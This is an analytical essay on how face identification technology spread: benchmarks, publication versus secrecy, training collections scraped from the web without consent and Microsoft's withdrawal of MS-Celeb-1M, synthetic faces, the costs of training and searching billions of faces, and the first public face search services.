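After many systems had scored near the top of the old test, researchers made harder ones. From 2015 to 2017, the US intelligence agencies' research office and NIST ran a series of challenges that ended with IJB-C, a collection of 138,000 face images and 11,000 videos. Its 3,531 people were chosen to avoid overlap with popular training collections, so a model can't score well by having been trained on the same people.

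Open models now perform well on the IJB-C test. AdaFace, released in 2022 by Minchul Kim, Anil Jain and Xiaoming Liu of Michigan State University, accepts about 97.4% of matching pairs while wrongly accepting one in 10,000 non-matching pairs. ArcFace, released in 2018, is still in use. Argueta and colleagues chose it for a police lineup experiment they published in 2026.

It is hard to say how far such models trail the commercial leaders of 2025 and 2026. The National Academies' figure of 99.9% for searches among 12 million people comes from clear photographs of cooperative subjects, while IJB-C includes blurred video and faces turned to the side, so the same program would score differently on the two. At the threshold used for its IJB-C score, AdaFace would return 100 false matches per search in a gallery of a million, so that score does not show that it could handle a gallery of 12 million.

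NIST's tests don't settle whether downloadable models match commercial software, because developers submit finished software and need not use the weights they have released. InsightFace's developers reported first place for visa photographs in NIST's verification test in October 2021, which shows that people who publish their methods can build software as good as any vendor's, though their free models may not be as good. The commercial leaders probably keep a real advantage on poor photographs and very large galleries, where an extra error in a thousand comparisons matters. That advantage may hardly matter to someone who has one decent snapshot and can look through the top ten results.

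### Would secrecy have made a difference?

Facebook's researchers knew their work had consequences outside computer science. They wrote in their paper's introduction that machines' inferiority to people had served as "a buffer from having to deal with these implications", then described how they had nearly closed that gap. Carnegie Mellon's experience is evidence that publication caused the spread. Its team put Google's name in the title of its software, used Google's loss and network designs, and had a working version in seven months. Without Google's paper, the team would have had to find another method.

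It might have found a similar method elsewhere. In June 2014, at the same conference as DeepFace, a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong presented DeepID, another deep network for faces, which scored slightly higher at 97.45%. Papers for that conference were due the previous autumn, months before Facebook's became public, so the Hong Kong group cannot have copied it. By December, three months before FaceNet, the group had reached 99.47% with a later version. That version was already trained to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart, which Schroff and colleagues acknowledged was similar to their own loss. FaceNet classified only about ten more pairs correctly.

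Both companies built on earlier research. In the DeepFace paper, Taigman and colleagues cite neural networks for face verification from 2005 and 2012, although Raji and Fried call DeepFace the first face recognition model trained with deep learning. Taigman and colleagues also drew on AlexNet, the network whose success at recognising objects in 2012 had persuaded much of the field to try deep learning. The idea of learning from triplets also predated FaceNet.

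Some of the later coincidences are weaker evidence. In June 2015, *Targeting Ultimate Accuracy* combined a deep network with a learned measure of distance, but its developers had had three months to read Google's paper. In January 2018, three groups posted closely related ways of adding a margin to classification within about two weeks of each other: AM-Softmax, ArcFace and CosFace, the last from the Chinese company Tencent. None had time to copy another, but all three built on the same work published the year before.

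Because several groups made similar discoveries at nearly the same time, keeping any one of these papers secret would have gained little time, probably less than a year in the case of DeepFace. The timing doesn't show what would have happened if every group had kept its methods secret, because the rivals were reading one another's papers and testing their systems on the same public photographs. Widespread secrecy might have slowed the field by years, but no single company could have imposed it, and a university group in Hong Kong had strong reasons to publish.

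Facebook and Google withheld their trained weights, which seems to have had more effect than withholding their methods would have had. Google's method was in free software within seven months, but a model with the same level of accuracy took up to 34 months to become available for download. Part of that delay would have happened anyway as public photograph collections grew and training improved. Still, someone who could write ordinary software but could not train a network had to wait until an organisation gave a good one away. By October 2015 at least two sources had given away models roughly as accurate as DeepFace, so one would have been available even if Oxford had kept its own model private.

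## Training photographs and attempts to withdraw them

Facebook and Google published their face recognition methods but did not release their training photographs, which left other groups short of data. Researchers at universities and companies ended the shortage by collecting faces from the web and sharing them. The largest shared collection had about 13,000 photographs in 2007, and by 2021 the largest had 260 million faces. The collectors did not ask the people in the pictures for permission. Microsoft withdrew one of the most popular collections in 2019, but researchers went on using it.

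### Faces from the web

Labeled Faces in the Wild, the collection that made DeepFace famous, consists of faces that a detection program found in Yahoo News photographs. *Clustering Millions of Faces by Identity* (2016) reports that it contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people, 4,069 of whom appear only once. The collection was therefore of little use for training, but it showed that researchers could gather faces without a studio or volunteers, whereas photographing 1,199 people for FERET had taken three years.

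Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, complained that good neural network software was free but no team had released a large set of faces to train it on. They built one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences from IMDb, a film website. Each celebrity's page had a main photograph, usually of that person alone, and a gallery of pictures tagged with the names of people in them. An existing face recognition program compared the faces in the gallery with the main photographs. The tags meant it only had to choose between the two or three people named for a picture, rather than among all 38,423 celebrities. The researchers then looked through the results and deleted mistakes. The matching ran on an ordinary PC, and the finished collection, CASIA-WebFace, held 494,414 photographs. A single network trained on it did better than Facebook's DeepFace on Labeled Faces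 in the Wild, with about a ninth as many training photographs.

Search engines allowed much larger collections. To build the MS-Celeb-1M dataset, Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) took a million names from Freebase, a public database of facts, and ranked them by how often they appeared on the web. They downloaded about 100 pictures for each of the top 100,000 names. They did not remove wrong pictures, arguing that there were too many pictures to check by hand and that neural networks tolerate some errors.

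*MegaFace* (Miller, Brossard and colleagues, 2015), from the University of Washington, used photographs of ordinary people instead of celebrities. The photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose owner, Yahoo, had just released 100 million of them for reuse. The program that collected them moved on to another user's account as soon as it found a photograph with faces, and it favoured group pictures because faces in the same picture nearly always belong to different people. The first MegaFace set supplied a million faces of strangers for testing searches. *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (2017) added a training set, so that researchers could compare methods without some having the advantage of private data.

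| Collection | Size | Source | Consent of the people shown | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (2007) | 13,233 images of 5,749 people | Yahoo News | None reported | No licence; a disclaimer about commercial use since 2019 |
| CASIA-WebFace (2014) | 494,414 images of 10,575 people | IMDb | None | On application |
| VGG-Face (2015) | 2.6 million images of 2,622 people | Web pictures of celebrities | None | Links to the pictures, for researchers |
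| MegaFace test set (2015) | 1 million faces of at least 690,572 people | Flickr | None reported | Public, for research |
| MS-Celeb-1M (2016) | About 10 million images of 100,000 people | Search engines | None | Non-commercial research, no redistribution |
| MegaFace training set (2017) | 4.7 million images of 672,000 people | Flickr | None | Public, for research |
| WebFace260M (2021) | 260 million faces of 4 million people; 42 million of 2 million after cleaning | Google image search | None reported | Research groups that sign a licence |

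The "none" entries come from Dulhanty and Wong (2020). *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* checked seven popular training sets and found informed consent in none of them. The Flickr photographs carried Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse, but the photographer grants the licence and the people in the picture have no say. According to Dulhanty and Wong, the head of Creative Commons warned in 2019 that copyright was a poor tool for protecting privacy. Later that year the New York Times showed that account details attached to MegaFace's photographs made it easy to identify the people in them.

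WebFace260M has come closest to matching the companies' private collections. To build it, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022, *WebFace260M*) took a million names from Microsoft's list and three million from IMDb, then downloaded between 25 and 200 pictures for each from Google. An earlier collection of 1.7 million pictures had taken 50 people a month to check by hand, and at that rate 260 million would have taken them almost 13 years. A good face recognition model makes each new collection less work to build because it can do this checking. The team used one to compare the pictures found under each name and keep the group that seemed to show the same person. They then trained a new model on what was left, used it to clean the collection again, and stopped after three rounds because a fourth brought no clear benefit.

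The extra photographs made the network much more accurate. Zhu and colleagues trained the same network with the same method twice, once on the best earlier public set, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and once on their own 42 million pictures. At a threshold that accepted one in 100,000 non-matching pairs, the network rejected 9.88% of matching pairs when trained on the earlier set and 2.98% when trained on the new one. A system trained on the new pictures ranked third among 430 entries in NIST's verification test in October 2020. The extra photographs did not make up for a lack of computing power, though. On the IJB-C test, a small network trained on all 42 million pictures accepted 94.2% of matching pairs, while a large one trained on only 5.8 million accepted 96.0%.

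### A survey of 133 collections

Raji and Fried surveyed 133 collections of face photographs created between 1976 and 2019. They included only collections of still photographs that they could find online. Together, the collections hold 145 million images of 17.7 million people. The average collection had about 2,000 images before 1996, 46,000 between 2007 and 2014, and 2.6 million after 2014.

Researchers sought consent less often as datasets grew. Those who ran photo sessions could explain the purpose to each volunteer, and many reported in their papers that they did. This became unmanageable with pictures taken from the web. One extension of Labeled Faces in the Wild added young faces found by searching Google for words such as "baby" and "teenager", and Raji and Fried note that collectors of children's pictures rarely asked even the parents for consent.

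The trend is clear, but the totals are less reliable. The survey reports 133 collections, but its four periods add up to 120. A single NIST test accounts for 14.4 million of the 17.7 million people, and outsiders could not train on its photographs. Raji and Fried date that test to 2013, but according to NIST, the more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people belong to its 2018 test. NIST's previous report, from April 2014, covered searches among 1.6 million people. The survey's average of 75,726 people per collection after 2014 must exclude the NIST test, which would alone bring the average across the 45 collections to 320,000. The total of 17.7 million probably also counts many celebrities several times.

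### Microsoft's withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M

In April 2019 the Financial Times reported on MS-Celeb-1M, drawing on an investigation by the researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. Companies connected with mass surveillance had used the collection in published research. Many of its "celebrities" were fairly ordinary people, and it also included critics of surveillance such as the filmmaker Laura Poitras and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. Guo and colleagues at Microsoft had already written that more than 90% of the million people on their list appeared in fewer than 30 web documents, although they supplied training pictures only for the top tenth.

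The download links had stopped working by the end of May. In June, *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy* (Roberts, 2019) described the collection as having quietly disappeared. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had taken the site down "because the research challenge is over". The company did not mention privacy or ask anyone to stop using the photographs. The creators of Tiny Images, a collection withdrawn over offensive labels, however, asked people to delete their copies.

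By then other people had the data. Dulhanty and Wong found MS-Celeb-1M on file-sharing networks. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version, with 5.2 million pictures of 93,431 people, as training data for a face recognition contest in 2019. The collection was easy to copy because Microsoft had supplied the pictures themselves, for researchers' convenience. Oxford had released VGG-Face as a list of links, some of which soon broke. *Face Clustering* (2017) reports that only 2.2 million of the 2.6 million pictures could still be downloaded, and that 1.7 million remained after duplicates were removed.

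*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) provides the best measurement of what happened next. It studied MS-Celeb-1M and two other collections. In December 2020, the researchers used the search engine Semantic Scholar to list papers that cited each collection or something derived from it, and found 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M. One researcher then read a sample of about a fifth of the papers to see which had actually used the data. The samples for all three collections totaled 946 papers.

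The MS-Celeb-1M sample contained 54 uses in papers published in 2020, which suggests about 270 in the full list. Of the 54, 11 involved the original collection, 17 involved derived collections such as cleaned versions, and 26 involved models already trained on the photographs. Even if Microsoft had erased every copy of its original files, about four fifths of these uses could have continued.

The true number of uses is probably higher, since Peng and colleagues could not find every derived collection and Semantic Scholar does not index every paper. Some of the 54 teams had probably started their work before the withdrawal, and others may never have heard about it, so the count does not mean that all of them defied it. The withdrawal may have put some researchers off, but it is unclear how many more papers would have used the collection if Microsoft had left it online.

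The licence had little effect either. It allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited passing the data on. Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Three restricted commercial use, nine explicitly allowed it, and nine had no licence. It is legally unclear whether a restriction on photographs also covers a model trained on them. In online discussions that Peng and colleagues collected, some developers said nearly everyone assumes it does not, because the alternative would be so inconvenient. This evidence is anecdotal but consistent with the projects' licences.

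### Did use of the collection fall later?

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023) found only four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. It compared this with the 21 in the earlier study and concluded that fewer systems were using withdrawn data.

The two counts are not comparable because they came from different kinds of search. Peng and colleagues started from six kinds of model that researchers often train on MS-Celeb-1M. They followed links from papers to code, then searched GitHub for each model's name and checked the first ten results. Chen and colleagues searched for the name of the collection, first on GitHub and then on Google. They found 13 projects, of which four were machine learning systems that used the collection. Their search could miss a project that offers ArcFace weights, because such a project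 may not mention the training photographs prominently. The difference between 21 and four could therefore come entirely from the search method. To find out whether use declined, someone would have to revisit the original 21 projects or repeat the original search.

Some critics of web-scraped data think withdrawal is the wrong remedy. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), which found pornography and racist stereotypes in a huge collection of web images and captions, urges the collection's creators to keep it accessible to researchers under a stricter licence. Outsiders cannot examine a collection for such problems once it is withdrawn, while those who already have copies can keep using them. People investigating face recognition have also found MS-Celeb-1M useful. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists two collections for fairness research that draw on it, and Dulhanty and Wong used the Imperial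 College version for their audit.

Dulhanty and Wong's audit suggests that removing someone's photographs from training data would give them little protection. They took an ArcFace model trained on the cleaned MS-Celeb-1M and searched for 2,000 people, half of whom were in the training data, among more than a million other faces. The model ranked the right person first in 79.7% of searches for people in the training data and 75.7% of searches for the others. The gap was almost seven percentage points for women and about one for men. These differences may be too large, because the test pictures also came from the web and some could have been in the training set.

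Researchers could also replace the collection. WebFace260M appeared two years after Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M and, even after cleaning, had 20 times as many people. Its creators reused Microsoft's list of names and did the first round of cleaning with a model trained on MS-Celeb-1M photographs, so a builder could benefit from Microsoft's work without downloading any of its pictures. When the creators later left out everyone in MS-Celeb-1M, accuracy on IJB-C fell only from 97.70% to 97.67%.

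### Synthetic faces

Computer-generated faces could eventually make web photographs unnecessary for training. A developer needs many pictures of each invented person, in different poses and lighting, and the people must look different enough from one another. In 2022 Microsoft researchers released DigiFace-1M, about 1.2 million pictures rendered from three-dimensional head models. A network trained on these alone scored 96.17% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, slightly more than a single DeepFace network had scored in 2014 with 4.4 million real photographs. Much of that gain came from better networks and training methods, but a developer could now match the 2014 result without scraping anyone's picture.

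Generators based on neural networks have since done better. One of them, Vec2Face, starts from an embedding that belongs to nobody and makes small changes to it to produce varied pictures of the same imaginary person. In 2025 its developers reported that training on pictures from an improved version gave higher average accuracy on five standard tests than training on CASIA-WebFace, a first for synthetic faces. This took at least 4 million generated pictures, compared with about half a million real ones in CASIA-WebFace. Models trained on synthetic faces were also more biased, and nearly all did no better than chance at telling twins apart.

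Models trained on synthetic faces remain much less accurate than those trained on the largest real collections. A model trained on 300,000 invented people from the original Vec2Face averaged 93.5% on the five tests, compared with 97.65% for one trained on WebFace260M's cleaned photographs. It made nearly three times as many errors, although the model trained on real faces had a larger network. The best generators also depend on real photographs. Vec2Face learned to draw faces from a million scraped pictures in the WebFace collection. DigiFace-1M depends less on web photographs, but models trained on it are less accurate.

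A strict ban on training with web photographs would therefore hurt developers who want the best performance. It would do much less to stop a small group, which could train on synthetic faces or download a model trained on real ones before the ban.

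## What computing costs and whom it keeps out

A builder with enough photographs still has to pay for the computing needed to train a model, create an embedding for every face in the gallery, and search the gallery. Salaries, failed experiments and collecting the photographs cost extra.

### Training a model

Schroff and colleagues trained Google's FaceNet on a cluster of ordinary processors for 1,000 to 2,000 hours. They do not say how many processors they used, but we can roughly estimate the amount of computation. One of their networks needs about 3.2 billion operations to process a face, counting multiplications and additions separately. Training on each face takes roughly three times as many, because the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter. If Google made ten passes through 200 million faces, which is a guess, training would have taken about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

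In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) assume that a dollar buys about 10¹⁷ operations, based on a 2021 server. At that price, training Google's 2015 face identification model would cost about $200. Google must have paid much more, since processors did far less per dollar in 2015 and no cluster runs at full speed. But even a hundred times as much would be only $20,000.

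As public collections came to include more people, training on them took more memory, because ArcFace compares each photograph with the direction of every person in the training set. With 10 million people and 1,024 photographs at a time, the scores from these comparisons alone fill about 41 gigabytes. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (An, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared each photograph with the right person's direction and a random tenth of the others, and accuracy stayed about the same. A single server could then train on 10 million people at about 2,500 photographs a second, five times as fast as when it used every direction. The technique dates from *Partial FC* (2020), and the code is public.

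At that speed, 20 passes through the 42 million cleaned photographs of WebFace260M take just under four days. If each of the server's eight graphics processors rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $1,500. A developer who needs ten attempts to find good settings would spend $15,000. A network trained on those photographs using an even faster version of the technique scored 97.51% on the IJB-C test, about the same as AdaFace.

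### Embedding and storing 3 billion faces

The same server could compute embeddings for 3 billion faces in two weeks, for about $5,300. That estimate is probably too high for the embedding alone, because running a network takes less computation than training it, but it leaves out the cost of downloading the pictures and finding the faces in them.

Hosted services charge far more than it costs to run a downloaded model. The GDELT Project's *AI In Production*, a cost estimate from a group that analyses television news, gives prices of $0.00006 to $0.0001 a picture at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That comes to between $180,000 and $300,000 for 3 billion pictures. These services describe pictures in general, not faces specifically, but the comparison suggests how much a builder can save by running a downloaded model. An operator who switches to a better model usually has to embed the whole gallery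 again.

Storage is cheap by comparison. An embedding of 512 numbers at 4 bytes each takes 2,048 bytes, so 3 billion faces need about 6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Rounding each number to a single byte cuts this to 1.5 terabytes but loses some precision. FaceNet used only 128 bytes per face, which would come to 384 gigabytes for 3 billion faces. The photographs need much more space, about 300 terabytes at 100 kilobytes each, but an operator can keep just their web addresses.

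### Searching them

The arithmetic of a search also takes little computing. In *Querying 3 billion vectors*, Boykis (2026) compared 3 million lists of 768 numbers with 1,000 queries on a MacBook. These 3 billion comparisons, as many as one search of a gallery of 3 billion faces would need, took about 13 seconds.

Boykis's laptop could hold all 3 million lists in memory, though, and it used each one a thousand times. A single search of 3 billion faces has to read 6 terabytes of embeddings and uses each one only once. Reading them from a disk at 5 gigabytes a second would take 20 minutes. Memory is much faster but much more expensive.

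Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police, had this problem. Its head of machine learning, Terence Liu, recalls in Biometric Update's *How Clearview developed its method for fast search* that the problem was less severe with 300 million images and became a research problem above a billion. Clearview sorted similar embeddings into buckets on disk and kept only a guide to the buckets in memory. If there are 100,000 buckets with 30,000 faces each, and the software opens the 100 most promising, it reads 3 million embeddings, or about 6 gigabytes, in a little over a second. It will sometimes miss the right person because their face is in a bucket it did not open.

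Much of this software was free. Biometric Update's *Clearview’s new storage system reduces stress on CPUs for database scalability* describes how Clearview combined two open-source programs, Faiss for searching embeddings and RocksDB for storing them. Clearview claims that the new system cut its computing costs by 80%. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, also said that storing and searching 40 billion images cost 36% less than 30 billion had before, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*. That would cut the cost per image by about half. Clearview gave only percentages, not the amounts it pays.

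The GDELT Project estimates that searching its 3 billion embeddings would cost $21,000 to $50,000 a month with an index it ran itself, held in memory at one byte per number with no backup. Its embeddings have 1,408 numbers each, so a gallery of 3 billion face embeddings with 512 numbers each might cost $8,000 to $18,000 a month. On Google's managed service, GDELT's collection could cost more than $9 million a month, mainly because Google charges for rebuilding the entire index every time the new data reaches a gigabyte. If the collection never changed, the service would cost about $99,000 a month.

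| Job | Assumptions | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on 42 million photographs | One rented server, 20 passes | $1,500 |
| Embed 3 billion faces | The same server, 2,500 faces a second | $5,300 |
| Embed 3 billion pictures through a hosted service | List prices | $180,000–300,000 |
| Search 3 billion faces | Own index in memory, one byte per number, no backup | $8,000–18,000 a month |
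| Search 3 billion general-purpose embeddings through Google's service | Collection grows every day | Over $9 million a month |

Search is therefore the largest computing cost for a service that stays online, and that cost depends heavily on technical skill. An individual can search a few million faces on a laptop but would struggle to pay for a gallery of billions. A small firm could afford one, since about 600 subscribers paying PimEyes's price of $29.99 would bring in $18,000 a month.

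### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

The cost of training matters more for other AI systems, some of which cost millions of dollars to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how such costs fall. If a developer invests *i* dollars, the performance *p* of the resulting AI model is

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

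The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and improves as hardware becomes better value for money. The function *f*ₐ converts those operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms.

These improvements reduce the cost of a fixed level of performance each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). They also let a fixed budget buy better performance (the performance effect), which helps the leaders too. A large company reaches a new capability first, followed by a smaller firm and then an individual, but by then the large company has more advanced capabilities.

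Leaders lose this advantage when they reach a performance ceiling, beyond which better scores are of little practical use. Followers keep improving and catch up. Pilz and colleagues give face recognition as an example, citing error rates as low as one in a thousand on visa photographs. Their example fits clear portraits better than blurred pictures from security cameras, where accuracy can still improve a lot.

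They cite two rates that make it possible to estimate how long the access effect takes. The value for money of graphics processors doubled about every two years, and the computing needed to classify pictures in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months. After *t* years, a capability that first cost *i*₀ would cost

*i*(*t*) = *i*₀ / 2^(*t*/2 + *t*/0.75).

The cost falls about 3.6-fold a year, so a capability that costs $10 million at first would cost $10,000 after about 5.4 years.

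Pilz and colleagues also report that the actual price of training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. The formula predicts about $6 for 2021, but this is a fairly weak check because its rate for algorithms also comes from ImageNet. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes a think tank's estimate of a 1,000-fold fall in five years, which is a similar rate but may rely on much the same trends.

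The 5.4-year estimate is imprecise. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the nine-month halving time has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Across that range, the fall from $10 million to $10,000 would take 2.8 to 10.2 years.

### Constant budgets, shared methods and borrowed models

Pilz and colleagues start from three simplifying assumptions, including constant budgets, and then relax them. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Growing budgets let the leaders reach a capability sooner but do not change the date when $10,000 is enough to reproduce it, so the lag gets longer.

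The model also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms. But some large companies design their own chips, and OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Such secrecy can delay followers. It was less of an obstacle in face recognition, where the scarce resource was training photographs. The model assumes that everyone has these.

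Finally, the model assumes that all developers train their own models, which is its least realistic assumption for faces. Once a good face identification model was available for download, the cost of training one no longer mattered to most builders. The access effect can help explain why so many groups could train a model worth giving away, but a small firm could download one instead of waiting five years for the price of training to fall.

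### Do small developers get the same savings?

The nine-month halving comes from image recognition. For language models, an earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where that gain came from. They trained small models with and without newer techniques and measured how much computing each needed to reach the same loss. Together, the techniques they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other research that the remaining techniques would contribute less than another factor of 10, so the total reduction for small models was less than 100-fold.

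Much of the missing improvement seems to depend on the size of the training run. The largest part came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended such trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, they suggest that the gain from better algorithms over ten years may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware.

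If the 20-fold figure applied to the worked example, costs would fall only about 1.9-fold a year, and the $10 million capability would take nearly 11 years to reach $10,000. The decline would probably be faster than that. At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, a run of 10¹⁶ operations costs about ten cents, whereas a small firm with $10,000 can buy 10²¹. The firm should therefore benefit more than the smallest models did, though less than the leaders. How much more is uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning, for which the researchers found little guidance.

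*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large models but suggests another reason for it. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers kept buying more computing power. If computing power stopped growing, they might put more effort into methods for small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This prediction is plausible, but it does not show that small developers have received equal savings so far.

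In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of computing. But the computing needed for a modest score of 15%, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers. At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the cost fell from about $1.3 million to $25,000 in little more than two years. When the researchers included small developers, the computing needed fell nearly 8,000-fold.

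These results do not necessarily contradict the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model from scratch, while a small developer may train on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Mertens and colleagues mention these "teacher models" as one possible reason some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. A developer who relies on a teacher model needs a leading developer to have built it first, and needs access to it.

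Running costs have fallen as well. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms contributed about threefold. Meanwhile, the price of running the leading models rose three- to 18-fold a year. A user with a fixed budget could therefore afford last year's performance much more easily, but not necessarily this year's best.

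The evidence from image recognition is more relevant to faces. The ImageNet cost fell from $1,000 to $5, so the savings clearly reached small builders with very little money. An earlier study, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the computing needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. None of these studies measured how quickly these costs and computing needs fell for face recognition.

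### When followers catch up

Diminishing returns could let small models catch up even if their developers never get larger budgets. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. They calculate the loss of a language model trained with *C* operations as

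*L*(*C*) = 1.7 + 1070 / *C*^0.155.

The loss can never go below 1.7, so the leader eventually gets very little for each extra dollar. At their growth rates, the gap in loss between the two developers peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as the follower.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year for everyone, including the follower. If the follower's algorithms improve only 1.35-fold a year, or 20-fold in a decade, the gap after ten years is about 0.30 instead of 0.09. The formula also gives only a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, and a small difference in loss can sometimes mean a large difference in what a model can do.

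Whether the follower catches up also depends on what people want from the technology. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, provided that both developers' computing keeps growing exponentially. On most measures without a limit, the gap remains or grows. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a better program adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. But programs with more computing power may go on beating the phone indefinitely.

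Fogelson and colleagues apply this to dangerous capabilities. If the harm depends on crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability, developers with small budgets should eventually cross it too. Other dangers depend on measures with no obvious limit, such as how many targets an attacker can attack or how quickly they can adapt to defences. Secret methods could slow these developers considerably, but they would still catch up on a measure with a limit as long as some progress reached them. The proof doesn't establish when they would catch up, and the gap may widen for years before it closes.

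Face identification fits both descriptions. A search can do no better than always listing the right person among its top ten results, but an agency that wants automatic alarms from ever larger galleries always benefits from fewer false matches. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a language model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. If reducing errors in face recognition takes anywhere near that much more compute, organizations with large budgets will keep their advantage in automatic surveillance long after small firms can name a stranger from a clear photograph.

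## Small firms that made the web searchable by face

Google and Facebook both built tools that could name strangers from their faces and decided not to release them. Neither company ever offered the public a face search of the web, and the cost of computing cannot explain why, since both had the engineers, the money and enormous numbers of photographs that people had given them. Much smaller firms then launched such searches, using photographs they had collected from other people's websites.

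### What Google and Facebook held back

In August 2010 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, told a conference at Lake Tahoe that a computer with 14 pictures of a person from the internet stood a good chance of identifying them, CBS News reported. In May 2011, by then executive chairman, he said that a database of faces would be "crossing the creepy line" and that Google was unlikely to build one. He also predicted that some other company would cross that line, according to Newser's *Google* (2011). On 31 May he said of face identification at another conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." He knew of nothing else that Google had built and then decided to stop, according to *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, a sceptical article by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

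Schmidt described the system in a talk at the University of Minnesota, which the Star Tribune reported. Google's software took pictures of a room and tried to name everyone in it. He said it had a 50% chance of identifying someone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online. The newspaper did not give a false alarm rate, and the 50% means little without one. Google built the system before deep neural networks transformed face recognition, so it was probably much less accurate than the searches that small firms sold later.

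Google was partly protecting its reputation. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* links the decision to complaints about earlier launches such as Buzz, a social network that had exposed its users' email contacts. Google's photo-sharing service, Picasa, already suggested matches for faces within a user's own pictures, so the company was evidently willing to offer face recognition on a small private collection but not across the whole web.

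Facebook's tool was made public by Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who revealed the existence of the face search company Clearview AI in January 2020 and published a book about it in 2023. In Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, she described watching a video from early 2017 of an engineer at Facebook's headquarters who wore a smartphone on the brim of his baseball cap. When he turned to look at someone, the phone said that person's name aloud. Naming a few people in a conference room is much easier than naming strangers in the street, although Facebook had the names and photographs of more than a billion people to work with.

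Hill concluded that both companies thought such a product was unethical and potentially illegal. It is hard to tell which reason mattered more, because a rich company with a billion users has much more to lose from a lawsuit than a start-up does.

Google and Facebook both bought small firms that worked on face recognition. In 2011, Google bought Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. In June 2012, Facebook bought Face.com, a Tel Aviv firm with ten employees, reportedly for $55 million to $60 million. Face.com made applications that found and tagged people in Facebook photographs. From 2010 it also let other developers use its software for free, and more than 10,000 were doing so by February 2011. Facebook shut down the service for outside developers after it bought the firm.

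Hill argues in *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition* that these purchases kept the technology from coming out earlier. That is plausible for a year or two, since developers lost an easy way to add face recognition to their products. But Facebook wanted Face.com's software for its own photo tagging. Yaniv Taigman, one of Face.com's founders, later led Facebook's DeepFace project, and his team published its method in 2014. The purchase therefore removed one service from the market and later helped competitors build better ones.

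### FindFace and the first public search

NtechLab, a Moscow firm, was probably the first company to cross Schmidt's line on a large scale. Artem Kukharenko, a graduate of Moscow State University, and the businessman Alexander Kabakov founded it in 2015. In its first year, its program came first in the MegaFace challenge, which tested searches among a million strangers. In February 2016 the firm launched FindFace, a website where anyone could upload a photograph and look for the person on VK, Russia's largest social network. The site had received more than a million visitors by May.

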